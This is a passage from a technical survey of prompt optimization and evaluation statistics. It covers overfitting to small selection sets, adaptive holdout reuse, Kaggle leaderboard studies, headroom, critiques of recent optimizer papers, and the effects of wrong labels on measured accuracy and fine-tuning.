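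| 76% | 66% | 11% |
| 66% | 28% | 1.5% |

The lucky score blocks nearly all harmful candidates, but also about nine in ten useful ones. Lock-in therefore helps when the prompt is already close to the best available, but wastes the search when better prompts could still be found.

Real rewrites often repeat many of the incumbent's answers. A candidate that does so shares some of the incumbent's luck, so it can beat the incumbent more easily than in this example.

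Hu and Tang found a pattern that fits lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what the model of a fresh selection set predicts. For changes accepted later, against an incumbent chosen on the same items, the gains were too high by 5.2 points, below the predicted 9.7. Having to beat an incumbent whose score was inflated by luck would produce this shortfall, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

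It is less clear that lock-in hurt the loops much. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a held-out gain of more than 1.8 points fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%. Most late candidates failed because they were no better than the incumbent. Another 14% of late candidates had smaller held-out gains, which the loops may have missed, but those gains are within measurement error.

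Drawing a new selection set each round would remove lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items and three runs, and the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the loops reused one set. The loops with fresh sets accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%. These loops also had fewer valid candidates per round, and three runs are too few to be conclusive. Still, the result is what one would expect if most proposals are harmful and each fresh set gives them another chance to pass by chance.

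### The theory of adaptive reuse

Statisticians worked on this kind of reuse long before language models rewrote prompts. If a developer fixes a list of k candidates before seeing any scores, a standard inequality limits how misleading the scores can be:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The number of items n is inside the exponential and k is not, so a modest increase in n allows a large increase in k. The inequality requires that the candidates do not depend on the items, but in a loop they do, because earlier scores on those items determine which prompt the model rewrites next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call such analysis adaptive and show how to restore a guarantee.

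*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by the same group, demonstrates the danger on pure noise. The data were 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, split evenly between a training set and a holdout set. An analyst picked the 500 variables that correlated best with the label in the training set, dropped those whose correlation did not recur in the holdout set, and built a classifier that took a vote of the rest. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had already used those examples to select the variables, so hundreds of small coincidences added up to inflate the score.

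Both papers address this by limiting how much the analyst learns about the holdout set. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares a classifier's average score on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score and discloses nothing else. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it stops answering after doing this a set number of times. In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

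Dwork and colleagues also give a guarantee that needs no added noise and depends on how many different sequences of answers the analyst could have received. If all the answers together fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b such sequences, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times the chance for a single fixed analysis.

This argument fits the loops in Hu and Tang's main study, where the selection set is used only to decide which of four candidates, if any, replaces the incumbent. Each round therefore has five possible outcomes, and 20 rounds have 5^20 possible histories, or about 100 trillion. With 10,000 selection items, the final score would be at most about 4 points too high with 95% probability. The limit rises to 26 points with 256 items. With 16 items it exceeds 100 points, so the theory guarantees nothing. These limits are worst cases, and the measured gaps were much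 smaller.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied similar reasoning to machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a team can't learn from small fluctuations.

To show what an ordinary leaderboard gives away, Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task:

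1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep those that score at least 50%.
3. For each test item, submit the majority answer among the ones kept.

Each set that passes the second step agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions on n items, the false gain is proportional to √(k / n). On new data, the final answers are still random guesses. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 public labels. The ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error stayed small, at about the level expected by chance among that many random guesses.

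They also suggest why people often reuse a test set without much trouble. An analyst who only checks whether a new model is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Greedy acceptance resembles a Ladder with a margin of zero, so it limits how much information leaks from the selection set but can accept small gains that are only noise. Even a proper margin may not be enough when there are few items, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples.

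### Little overfitting on public test sets

The theory led researchers to expect overfitting to the public test sets that the field had reused for years. When they checked in 2019, they found surprisingly little.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, by closely following the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new sets. But each point of improvement on the old sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones, even though later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old sets. Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old sets.

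*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 machine learning competitions hosted on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. Since the split is usually random, a public score well above the private one suggests overfitting to the public part. In the contests scored by accuracy, the two scores were usually close. In the largest of these, the difference between them was about 1 percentage point at most, even among the top tenth of submissions.

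Five of the 34 accuracy contests had clearly larger differences. In one, the organizers had not split the data randomly. The other four had small test sets. One had 90 public items, one had 209 private items, one had 100 private items, and one had about 4,000 items from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

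Later work has qualified this account but not overturned it. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. It ranks the agents against the private leaderboards because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

### Set size and the kind of search

Much of the disagreement between these findings and Hu and Tang's comes from the difference in the number of test items. Suppose 80 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, each differs from it on one item in ten, and their errors are independent. With 16 items, the best candidate would appear to be about 19 points better than the incumbent. The most popular accuracy contest in the Kaggle study drew 35,247 submissions, but its public test set had 249,344 items. Under the same assumptions, the best submission would appear to be only about a quarter of a point better. The apparent gain is smaller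 because the contest had over 15,000 times as many items, which far outweighs the effect of having about 440 times as many candidates.

Competitors' models also tend to resemble one another. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best entries in a photo-rating contest failed on roughly the same items. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania and colleagues suggest this similarity as one explanation for the lack of overfitting. When models' errors are correlated, there are fewer separate chances of a lucky score, as with the candidates in a single round.

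How far a high score can be trusted also depends on how common real improvements are. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that in most contests it was easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. A high score in such a contest usually reflects a better model. In Hu and Tang's loops, real improvements became rare after the first rewrite, so a late candidate's high score on 16 items was probably due to luck.

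Finally, searches differ in how closely they follow the score. A competitor who develops a new method and submits it now and then gets little information from the public leaderboard, but an automatic search that adjusts a model to raise its public score gets much more, even when the test set is large. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* describes a case from a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson.

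The 2020 paper reports that one team tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's public results showed a sharp peak that did not appear in its private results, and the team fell from first place to eighth when the organizers revealed the private ranking. Eighth among nearly 2,000 participants is still a strong result, so the tuning inflated the team's public score without ruining its model.

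## Room for improvement: when prompt optimization helps

Hu and Tang's loop gained far more on TREC from a one-sentence instruction than from one that already worked, because the one-sentence instruction left more to improve. Headroom is the gain still available from a starting prompt:

headroom = true accuracy of the best prompt the optimizer could reach − true accuracy of the starting prompt

Headroom is never negative, because keeping the starting prompt is always an option. It is also the upper limit on the true gain from a run, whatever the selection scores are. When headroom is zero, no change can improve true performance, so selecting prompts with a noisy test can only leave it the same or make it worse.

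Headroom is usually smaller than the distance to a perfect score. The invented classifier's starting prompt gets 71% of requests right, which is 29 points short of perfect. Suppose 10 of those points come from wrong labels, 12 from requests in coded slang that the model doesn't understand, and 7 from medical questions that the prompt doesn't cover. A new prompt can then recover only the 7 points lost on medical questions.

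Nobody can observe headroom directly. The held-out gain of an optimized prompt gives a cautious estimate, since a better prompt may exist. The best selection score among many candidates tends to overestimate headroom because of the winner's curse.

### Six optimizers on four tasks

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied optimization in programs that combine several language-model calls. They ran six methods, including APE and OPRO, three times on each of four tasks, for 72 runs. Each run used Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, with 20 training questions and 100 test questions. In 49% of the runs, the optimized prompt scored below the zero-shot prompt, a plain instruction with no examples or tuning.

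The exception was HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended requests to an assistant, where all six methods beat the zero-shot prompt, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the optimized prompts led Haiku to use a format it could produce but did not use by default. They conclude that optimization helps only on tasks where the model has this kind of unused ability.

The result reversed on a second model, Amazon's Nova Lite, where five of the six methods scored 0.7 to 1.6 points below the zero-shot prompt on HelpSteer2 and one scored above it. If the explanation is right, room for improvement depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may default to a format that another does not.

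Across all four tasks on Nova Lite, 14 of the 24 combinations of method and task averaged below the zero-shot prompt, seven averaged above it and three tied. But 22 of the 24 averages were within 2 points of the zero-shot score, a difference too small to detect reliably with 100 test questions. The largest loss was 4.4 points, on a set of user requests called WildBench.

One of the six methods, PROSE, tries to avoid fragile prompts. Its selection score gives 70% of the weight to a prompt's average score, 15% to how steady its scores are, and 15% to a penalty for bad worst cases. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable advantage in robustness, and on Nova Lite, PROSE did not beat the zero-shot prompt on any task. Steadiness and worst cases are hard to measure on 20 questions, so including them may have added more noise than information.

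Zhang and colleagues also tested whether developers need to optimize the prompts of cooperating models together. They paired each of ten versions of one model's prompt with each of ten versions of another's, and checked whether particular pairs did better or worse than the two prompts' separate effects would predict. These interactions were never statistically significant (p > 0.52), which supports tuning each prompt separately in the systems they tested. Other systems may behave differently, since *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) reports that the gains from optimizing groups of models depend on the system's design.

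### What the 49% figure supports

If none of the methods had any effect, noise would still put about half of the runs below the zero-shot score, so the 49% figure doesn't show that optimization made half of the prompts worse.

Zhang and colleagues call the result "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip". Their binomial test treats the 72 runs as independent, but the runs on each task share a zero-shot baseline and the same test questions. If the zero-shot prompt happened to do well on those 100 questions, most of that task's 18 runs would appear to fail. The evidence is therefore closer to four comparisons than to 72. Even if all 72 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 37% to 60%.

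The same dependence weakens the positive result. The six methods beat the same baseline on the same questions, so their gains are not six independent confirmations. Still, a gain of 6.8 points is less likely to be due to luck than a gain of 1 or 2.

It is also unclear which runs the 49% figure covers. The abstract applies it to all four tasks, while the conclusion applies it to the three tasks other than HelpSteer2. The arithmetic supports the abstract. In 72 runs, 35 failures is 48.6%, but no whole number of failures in 54 runs rounds to 49%. The revised abstract of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* keeps the 49% figure for 72 runs and gives the model as Claude Haiku 4.5.

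If every HelpSteer2 run beat the baseline, all 35 failures came from the other three tasks, which would have a combined failure rate of 65%. A pooled failure rate near 50% can therefore obscure the difference between one task where optimization usually works and three where it usually doesn't.

A failure rate also leaves out the size of the changes. A method that gains 6 points on one task and loses half a point on three others fails on most tasks but raises average performance by more than a point.

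### A ten-minute test for headroom

Zhang and colleagues propose a quick check to run before a full optimization. The developer writes or generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 questions, and goes ahead only if the best candidate beats the zero-shot prompt by 2 points.

This test uses the highest of several noisy scores, so the winner's curse inflates its estimate of headroom. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the zero-shot prompt, answers are either right or wrong, and each candidate differs from the zero-shot prompt on one question in ten. The best candidate would appear about 11 points better if the errors were independent, and about 8 points better if half the noise variance were shared. Someone using the test would usually decide to optimize, even though no candidate was better than the zero-shot prompt.

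Scores that give partial credit can be less noisy. But for the best of ten equally good candidates to lead by less than 2 points on average, each measured difference must have a standard deviation below 1.3 points. With 20 questions, the standard deviation of the difference on a single question must be below about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The scores of two different answers to an open-ended request could easily differ by more.

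The rule has also barely been tested. Zhang and colleagues developed it on the same four tasks, and only one of them, HelpSteer2, showed a clear gain. Any measure that ranked HelpSteer2 first would separate the success from the failures, and a random ranking would do so one time in four. A proper test would use the rule to predict outcomes on new tasks before running an optimizer on them.

Rescoring the best candidate on 20 fresh questions would remove this bias, but in the right-or-wrong example the standard error would still be about 7 points, far too large for a 2-point threshold.

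### A research agent that improved on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of a real gain. The agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents and writing a report with citations. One model plans the work, and another searches for evidence. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to optimize both models' prompts.

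The score for each task, from 0 to 1, is

score = answer correctness × weighted average of four citation scores

A wrong answer makes the whole score zero. The four citation scores measure whether links work, sources are relevant, sources support the claims, and the numbering is correct.

GEPA used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the training or validation data. The average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Two more optimization runs produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same test set.

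In the first run, the validation score rose by 0.202, about two and a half times the gain on the test set. The spread of the test results implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks, so picking the best of several candidates could easily produce the difference between the two gains by chance.

Lumer and colleagues also scored each part of the reward separately, on 200 of the test tasks:

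| Part of the score | Starting prompts | Optimized prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.895 | 0.925 | +0.030 |
| Links work | 0.827 | 0.913 | +0.086 |
| Sources are relevant | 0.804 | 0.898 | +0.094 |
| Sources support the claims | 0.527 | 0.622 | +0.095 |
| Citations are numbered correctly | 1.000 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

The numbering was already perfect, so it could not improve. For the other parts, how far a score started below perfect poorly predicted how much it improved. Support for claims started 0.473 below perfect and relevance 0.196 below, yet both improved by almost the same amount.

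The useful edits were rules that the agent could already follow but had not received. They told it to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that a page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. These rules resemble the unused format that Zhang and colleagues describe.

GEPA also filled nearly half of the two prompts with training questions and their answers. This material can't explain much of the validation gain, because training and validation tasks shared no topics. On the 24 training questions, the optimized prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the memorized answers had no benefit, although a gain measured on 24 tasks is too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

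To see whether a person could have written the useful part of the optimized prompts, Lumer and colleagues removed the memorized answers and tested what was left on 100 tasks. This reduced version gained 0.047, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts. Lumer and colleagues call the reduced version a hand-written recipe, but its rules came from GEPA's search, so the test doesn't show that a developer would have thought of them.

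Another experiment varied the feedback given to the rewriting model, which normally included how the agent had done on each part of the score. When the model received only the overall score, GEPA's average held-out gain fell from 0.075 to −0.021. Each figure is an average of two runs. One of the overall-score runs found no improvement to keep, so the negative average comes almost entirely from the other, whose held-out score fell by about 0.04 although its validation score rose. The experiment suggests that detailed feedback helps, but one losing run is weak evidence that giving only the overall score does harm.

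### Gains and losses item by item

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted how many answers each optimization fixed and how many it broke. Their optimizer used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. It ran for up to three rounds and always continued from the latest prompt, even if it had scored lower than the one before.

Of 19 runs, 17 returned a changed prompt, and 12 of those prompts scored higher on validation than the starting prompt. Nine of the 12 also scored higher on the test set. The other three each got one fewer test item right, a change too small to count as evidence of harm. The paper's discussion mentions four losses, but its results list only three.

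The 17 changed prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set. About two thirds of the validation gain carried over to new items, even though most runs had only 14 to 32 validation items.

The next table adds McNemar's test p-values calculated from Mitra and Mahmud's counts. Hearsay is a set of legal questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. In PUPA, a model must remove private details from a request before passing it to another model.

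| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fixed | Broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3% | 50.0% | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 65.8% | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% | 71.1% | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | 40.5% | 45.2% | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 69.4% | 8 | 9 | 1.00 |
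| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% | 73.5% | 7 | 6 | 1.00 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% | 77.2% | 31 | 23 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 81.0% | 83.3% | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |

Only two of the nine changes are individually significant, and only the PUPA gain with GPT-4.1 Mini remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. The overall pattern still favours optimization, since seven of the nine changes are positive and the two largest gains exceed 20 points.

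The counts also show whether a prompt had little effect or fixed many cases while breaking many others. With GPT-4o-mini, the new Hearsay prompt fixed eight of 49 cases and broke nine, for a net loss of one. Some of those changes may be random variation, but a developer who cares about particular cases would want to look at the nine that broke.

Mitra and Mahmud ran ten further optimizations on Hearsay with the same model, half of them with feedback about which answers the last edit had fixed or broken. Test accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points with this feedback and 5.7 without it, or nearly three questions. All ten runs continued from the same first-round prompt and used the same 49 test questions, so they are evidence of possible harm from further editing that one prompt rather than ten separate cases of harm.

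### A reported collapse from 62% to 34%

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026), which compares several optimizers on difficult arithmetic problems, reports the largest loss in these studies. The starting prompt scored 62.4% on 50 test items. After optimization on 30 training items with Singh's own version of GEPA, the average score over five runs was 34.0%. Singh's extended optimizer, MAGE, reached 46.4%, still 16 points below the starting prompt.

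Singh describes the starting prompt and GEPA's prompts as using the same plain-instruction scaffold (the fixed structure around a prompt), so a difference in scaffold probably doesn't explain the gap. Only the MIPROv2 comparison used a scaffold with an instruction to reason step by step before answering, and there accuracy fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, a small change given how much the runs varied.

Singh attributes GEPA's result to overfitting. But an overfitted prompt should do well on its training items, and in the one run with detailed scores, GEPA's training accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, or from 10 correct answers to 12.

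The starting prompt's scores are also inconsistent. It scored 62.4% on the test items but 33.3% on the training items in that run, and elsewhere Singh gives the same model's starting accuracy as about 33%. The training items may have been harder, but a gap that wide would be unusual if the split was random. If the starting accuracy under the optimizer's conditions was 33%, GEPA's 34.0% is almost no change. This pattern could arise if fixed and optimized prompts were scored differently, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

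Two other figures raise doubts about the records. Singh notes that one reported starting accuracy, 41.7%, is impossible with 30 right-or-wrong items. On a logic task with 50 test items, OPRO's recorded score is 79.2% in every run, which would require 39.6 correct answers. Until someone rescores the starting and optimized prompts with the same software, the collapse is poor evidence that optimization did harm.

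Singh's test of a small phone assistant shows that a large gain can be misleading. The assistant was supposed to book a cab for any transport request, but did so only 5% of the time and usually set an alarm instead. Optimization raised this to 95%. The model could clearly do the task but didn't by default, so there was real room for improvement. But all 20 requests called for a cab, so a prompt that told the assistant always to book one would get a perfect score. The test can't show whether the new prompt made the assistant book cabs that nobody wanted.

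### A simple search that matched GEPA's average

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) asked how much of the gain comes from an optimizer's more elaborate steps. Chen's simple search repeatedly shows a language model a few random training examples and asks for a prompt, then keeps the prompt that scores best on validation items. Like APE, it never shows the model its mistakes.

The comparison covered six tasks and two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. In HoVer, a model checks claims against several documents, and LiveBench-Math is a set of mathematics problems.

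| Task | GEPA, Qwen3-8B | Simple search, Qwen3-8B | GEPA, GPT-4.1-mini | Simple search, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +23.0 | +21.0 | +28.9 | +22.9 |
| IFBench | +2.0 | +5.3 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| HoVer | +19.7 | +23.0 | +9.3 | +14.3 |
| PUPA | +6.0 | +8.5 | +9.3 | +13.3 |
| AIME-2025 | +12.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | +5.6 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.7 |

(Changes in test score from the starting prompt, in percentage points.)

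On GPT-4.1-mini, both methods averaged 61.1%, up from 50.2% for the starting prompts. They tied partly because the simple search did poorly in its first HoVer run, so Chen reported a run with more than ten times the budget. With the first run, the simple search would have averaged 59.6%.

Chen also tested MIPROv2 and a version of GEPA that merges prompts. Of the 48 final prompts from all four optimizers, 45 scored above the starting prompt, one tied and two scored below. These are mostly single runs, so small differences between methods mean little. But the pattern is very different from the one in the coin-flip study, and the large gains on HotpotQA and HoVer are unlikely to be noise.

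Both losses were on Qwen3-8B. MIPROv2 lowered the PUPA score by 2.9 points, and the merging version of GEPA lowered the IFBench score by 9.5. On AIME-2025, MIPROv2 raised accuracy from 47.3% to 58.0%, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had reported a 7-point loss for the same optimizer, model and contest. MIPROv2 therefore does not consistently lower accuracy in that setting.

The effect of a larger search budget depended on the task. On HoVer, it raised the simple search's test score by 9 points with GPT-4.1-mini and by nearly 13 with Qwen3-8B. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy with both models, a pattern consistent with overtuning. Chen ran this test only once per model.

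The choice of validation items mattered too. For AIME-2025 on Qwen3-8B, Chen compared two sets of 15 items from the same pool. Selecting the prompt on the first 15 items gave a test score of 46.0%, slightly below the starting prompt's 47.3%. Selecting it on a random 15 gave 55.3%, about the same as using all 45. A validation set that doesn't resemble future inputs can therefore erase the gain, and repeating measurements on that set would not reveal the problem.

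On IFBench with GPT-4.1-mini, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on the validation items and 51.5% on the test items. Luck can explain only part of this 45-point gap, which is the kind Chen describes as a winner's curse. The budget and score imply 20 candidates and 30 validation items. If all 20 prompts were truly 51.5% accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score only about 17 points too high. The test items were probably harder or of a different kind, in which case the starting prompt would have had a gap too.

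### Which edits go with gains and losses

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for kinds of prompt edits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 runs on 11 benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy between pairs with that edit and pairs without it. They weighted the pairs so that both groups had similar starting prompts, models and datasets.

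The correlation between the distance to a perfect score and the gain from an edit was only 0.047 (p = 0.053). As in the research agent's results, a low score doesn't mean that a new prompt can raise it.

Four associations remained significant after a correction for multiple tests:

| Type of edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant text | step-by-step symbol tasks | −6.0 points |
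| More prompts to check one's own reasoning | step-by-step symbol tasks | +6.2 points |
| Added reminders such as "make sure to" | mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | logic | −8.3 points |

The results for brevity and self-checking are plausible, because a model may solve these tasks more reliably when it writes out its reasoning. The other two results are less certain. The loss from reminders comes mainly from one arithmetic dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. On the mathematics tasks, the starting prompts already averaged 97%, so edits could lower scores a lot but barely raise them.

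Gong and Wen present word count as independent support for the finding about irrelevant text, but on the symbol tasks, more irrelevant text went with a 6.0-point loss, while more words went with a 9.7-point gain. Extra length may therefore help when the added words are useful.

Gong and Wen also caution that these findings are correlational. An optimizer may add reminders because a prompt is already failing, and it often makes several changes at once. Testing whether the reminders cause the loss would require adding them to randomly chosen prompts and leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged.

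### Conditions that recur

The clearest gains occurred when the starting prompt left out something that the score rewarded and the model could already do. The research agent needed rules about citations, and Haiku needed a particular format on HelpSteer2. PUPA also fits, since a prompt can state what to remove and what to keep. PUPA scores improved in both of Mitra and Mahmud's runs and in seven of the eight results Chen reports. In most of these cases, though, researchers identified the missing instruction only after seeing the gain, so it is not yet clear how well anyone can spot such room for improvement in advance.

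The name of a benchmark is a much weaker guide to whether optimization will help. On AIME-2025 with GPT-4.1 Mini, Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer lowered the score by one problem out of 30, while GEPA raised it by 8 points in Chen's test. On IFBench with the same model, Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer gained 23.8 points and GEPA only 1.7. The two studies used different starting prompts and divided the data differently. The subject may matter less than how much the starting prompt already covers and how closely the selection items resemble the test items.

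The evidence on detailed feedback is mixed. It seemed important for the research agent, but Chen's simple search, which didn't use any, did about as well as GEPA on average. GEPA still did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, where a model has to complete several steps and a record of its mistakes may show which step failed. When the prompt is missing a simple rule, a few examples may be enough for a language model to guess it.

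These studies show fewer real losses than the title *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* suggests. Most of the reported drops are a few points or a few test items, and the baselines for the one large drop are inconsistent. The risk of harm is more credible when the prompt already worked well, the selection items did not resemble the test set, or the search continued after the useful changes had run out. In each case, the selection score can keep rising when there is little or nothing left to gain.

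## Wrong labels and biased graders

Even a large selection set can mislead if its labels are wrong. The harm depends on whether the errors are random or favour some candidates over others.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose each label in a two-class task, such as harmful or harmless, is wrong with probability r, whatever the request and whatever the classifier answers. A classifier with true accuracy a earns a mark when it and the label are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with two classes a wrong answer always matches a flipped label. Therefore

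measured accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r = (1 − 2r) × a + r

When two classifiers are compared, the final r cancels:

measured difference = (1 − 2r) × true difference

With r = 0.2, differences in measured accuracy shrink to 60% of their true size, and a perfect classifier scores only 80%. In the harmful-request example, a starting prompt with a true accuracy of 71% scores 62.6% on average, and a final prompt with 69% scores 61.4%, so a 2-point loss looks like a loss of 1.2 points. The better prompt still scores higher on average when r is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the worse prompt scores higher on average.

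The flips shrink the difference but not the noise around it. When two classifiers disagree about a request, exactly one matches the label, whether or not the label is right, so the share of discordant items stays the same. The number of items a test needs is proportional to 1 / difference², so r = 0.2 multiplies it by 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8. The test that needed 1,960 items to detect a 2-point loss now needs about 5,450. With r = 0.4, it would need 25 times as many as with correct labels.

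Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for any number of classes c, provided every wrong label is equally likely. If a fraction r of the labels are wrong, differences in measured accuracy equal the true differences multiplied by 1 − cr / (c − 1). With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the multiplier is about 0.78. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with 36% of the labels wrong, and its measured and true accuracy followed the predicted line almost exactly throughout training.

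### Flips that depend on the class

Toner and Storkey also prove that evenly spread random flips are the only label errors that keep the best candidate ranked first for any candidates and data. Suppose half of the requests are harmful, and labelers miss 30% of the harmful ones but never mislabel a harmless one.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless requests let through | 90% | 98% |
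| True accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Average measured accuracy | 78% | 80% |

Prompt A is better, but prompt B scores higher because it is marked correct whenever it misses a harmful request that the labellers also missed. A larger set labelled the same way would only make B's lead more certain.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a weaker guarantee that covers this case. If the correct label is the most common one within each class, a perfect classifier still gets the highest average score, which would be 85% here. They also derive an upper limit on a classifier's true error from the gap between its measured accuracy and that maximum. The limit is 17.5 points for prompt A and 12.5 for prompt B. Both limits hold, since the true errors are 10 and 11 points, but they don't show which prompt is better.

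The resulting mistakes can be large. Toner and Storkey fitted decision trees of different depths to data in which 42% of the labels were swapped within pairs of classes. The depth with the highest measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

### How training memorizes wrong labels

Wrong labels can do more damage in training, where they change the model. Early in training, examples that share a pattern push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the effects of randomly wrong labels conflict and partly cancel. Once the model fits most of the correctly labelled examples, the remaining training error comes mainly from the wrong labels, and the model reduces it by memorizing individual examples. It may then give the same wrong labels to similar new inputs.

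In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and others showed that ordinary deep networks could fit an entire training set even when its labels were random. The same year, Arpit and others found that networks don't memorize everything from the start. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), a paper on training with wrong labels, networks first learn simple patterns from the clean data and later fit the contradictory labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that memorizing wrong labels requires the weights to move far from their initial values.

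*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured the two phases in small networks. With 40% of the labels wrong, the networks still predicted the correct class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training examples after five epochs (passes through the training data). Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. The networks began to memorize the wrong labels around epoch 10 to 12, and test accuracy fell as they memorized more. By epoch 200, they reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

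How much wrong labels lower accuracy depends partly on the amount of data. Chen and colleagues consider eight possible inputs, with a quarter of the labels wrong. With one training example per input, a classifier that fits every label is correct about 75% of the time. With 32 examples, each input has several labels, and in their example the most common one is always correct. The classifier with the highest training accuracy then fits only 75% of the labels but is correct on every input. Memorization is therefore a danger mainly when a model is flexible enough to treat each example as a separate case.

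### Wrong labels in fine-tuned language models

A pretrained language model already has some ability before fine-tuning, so its starting point is a meaningful baseline. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models after flipping some of the training labels, then tested them all on correct labels. In one task, the models classified reviews as positive or negative:

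| Model | Before fine-tuning | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.1% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 70.0% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 1.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 finished 12 points below its starting accuracy, so optimization was harmful here. Its final accuracy is close to the 60% that Chen and colleagues' analysis predicts for a model that memorizes its labels, but the results don't include accuracy during training, so we can't confirm that memorization caused the drop.

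The other two models scored near zero at first because an answer counted as correct only if its text matched the label. Much of their improvement may come from learning the answer format, and that gain can hide any damage to their judgment.

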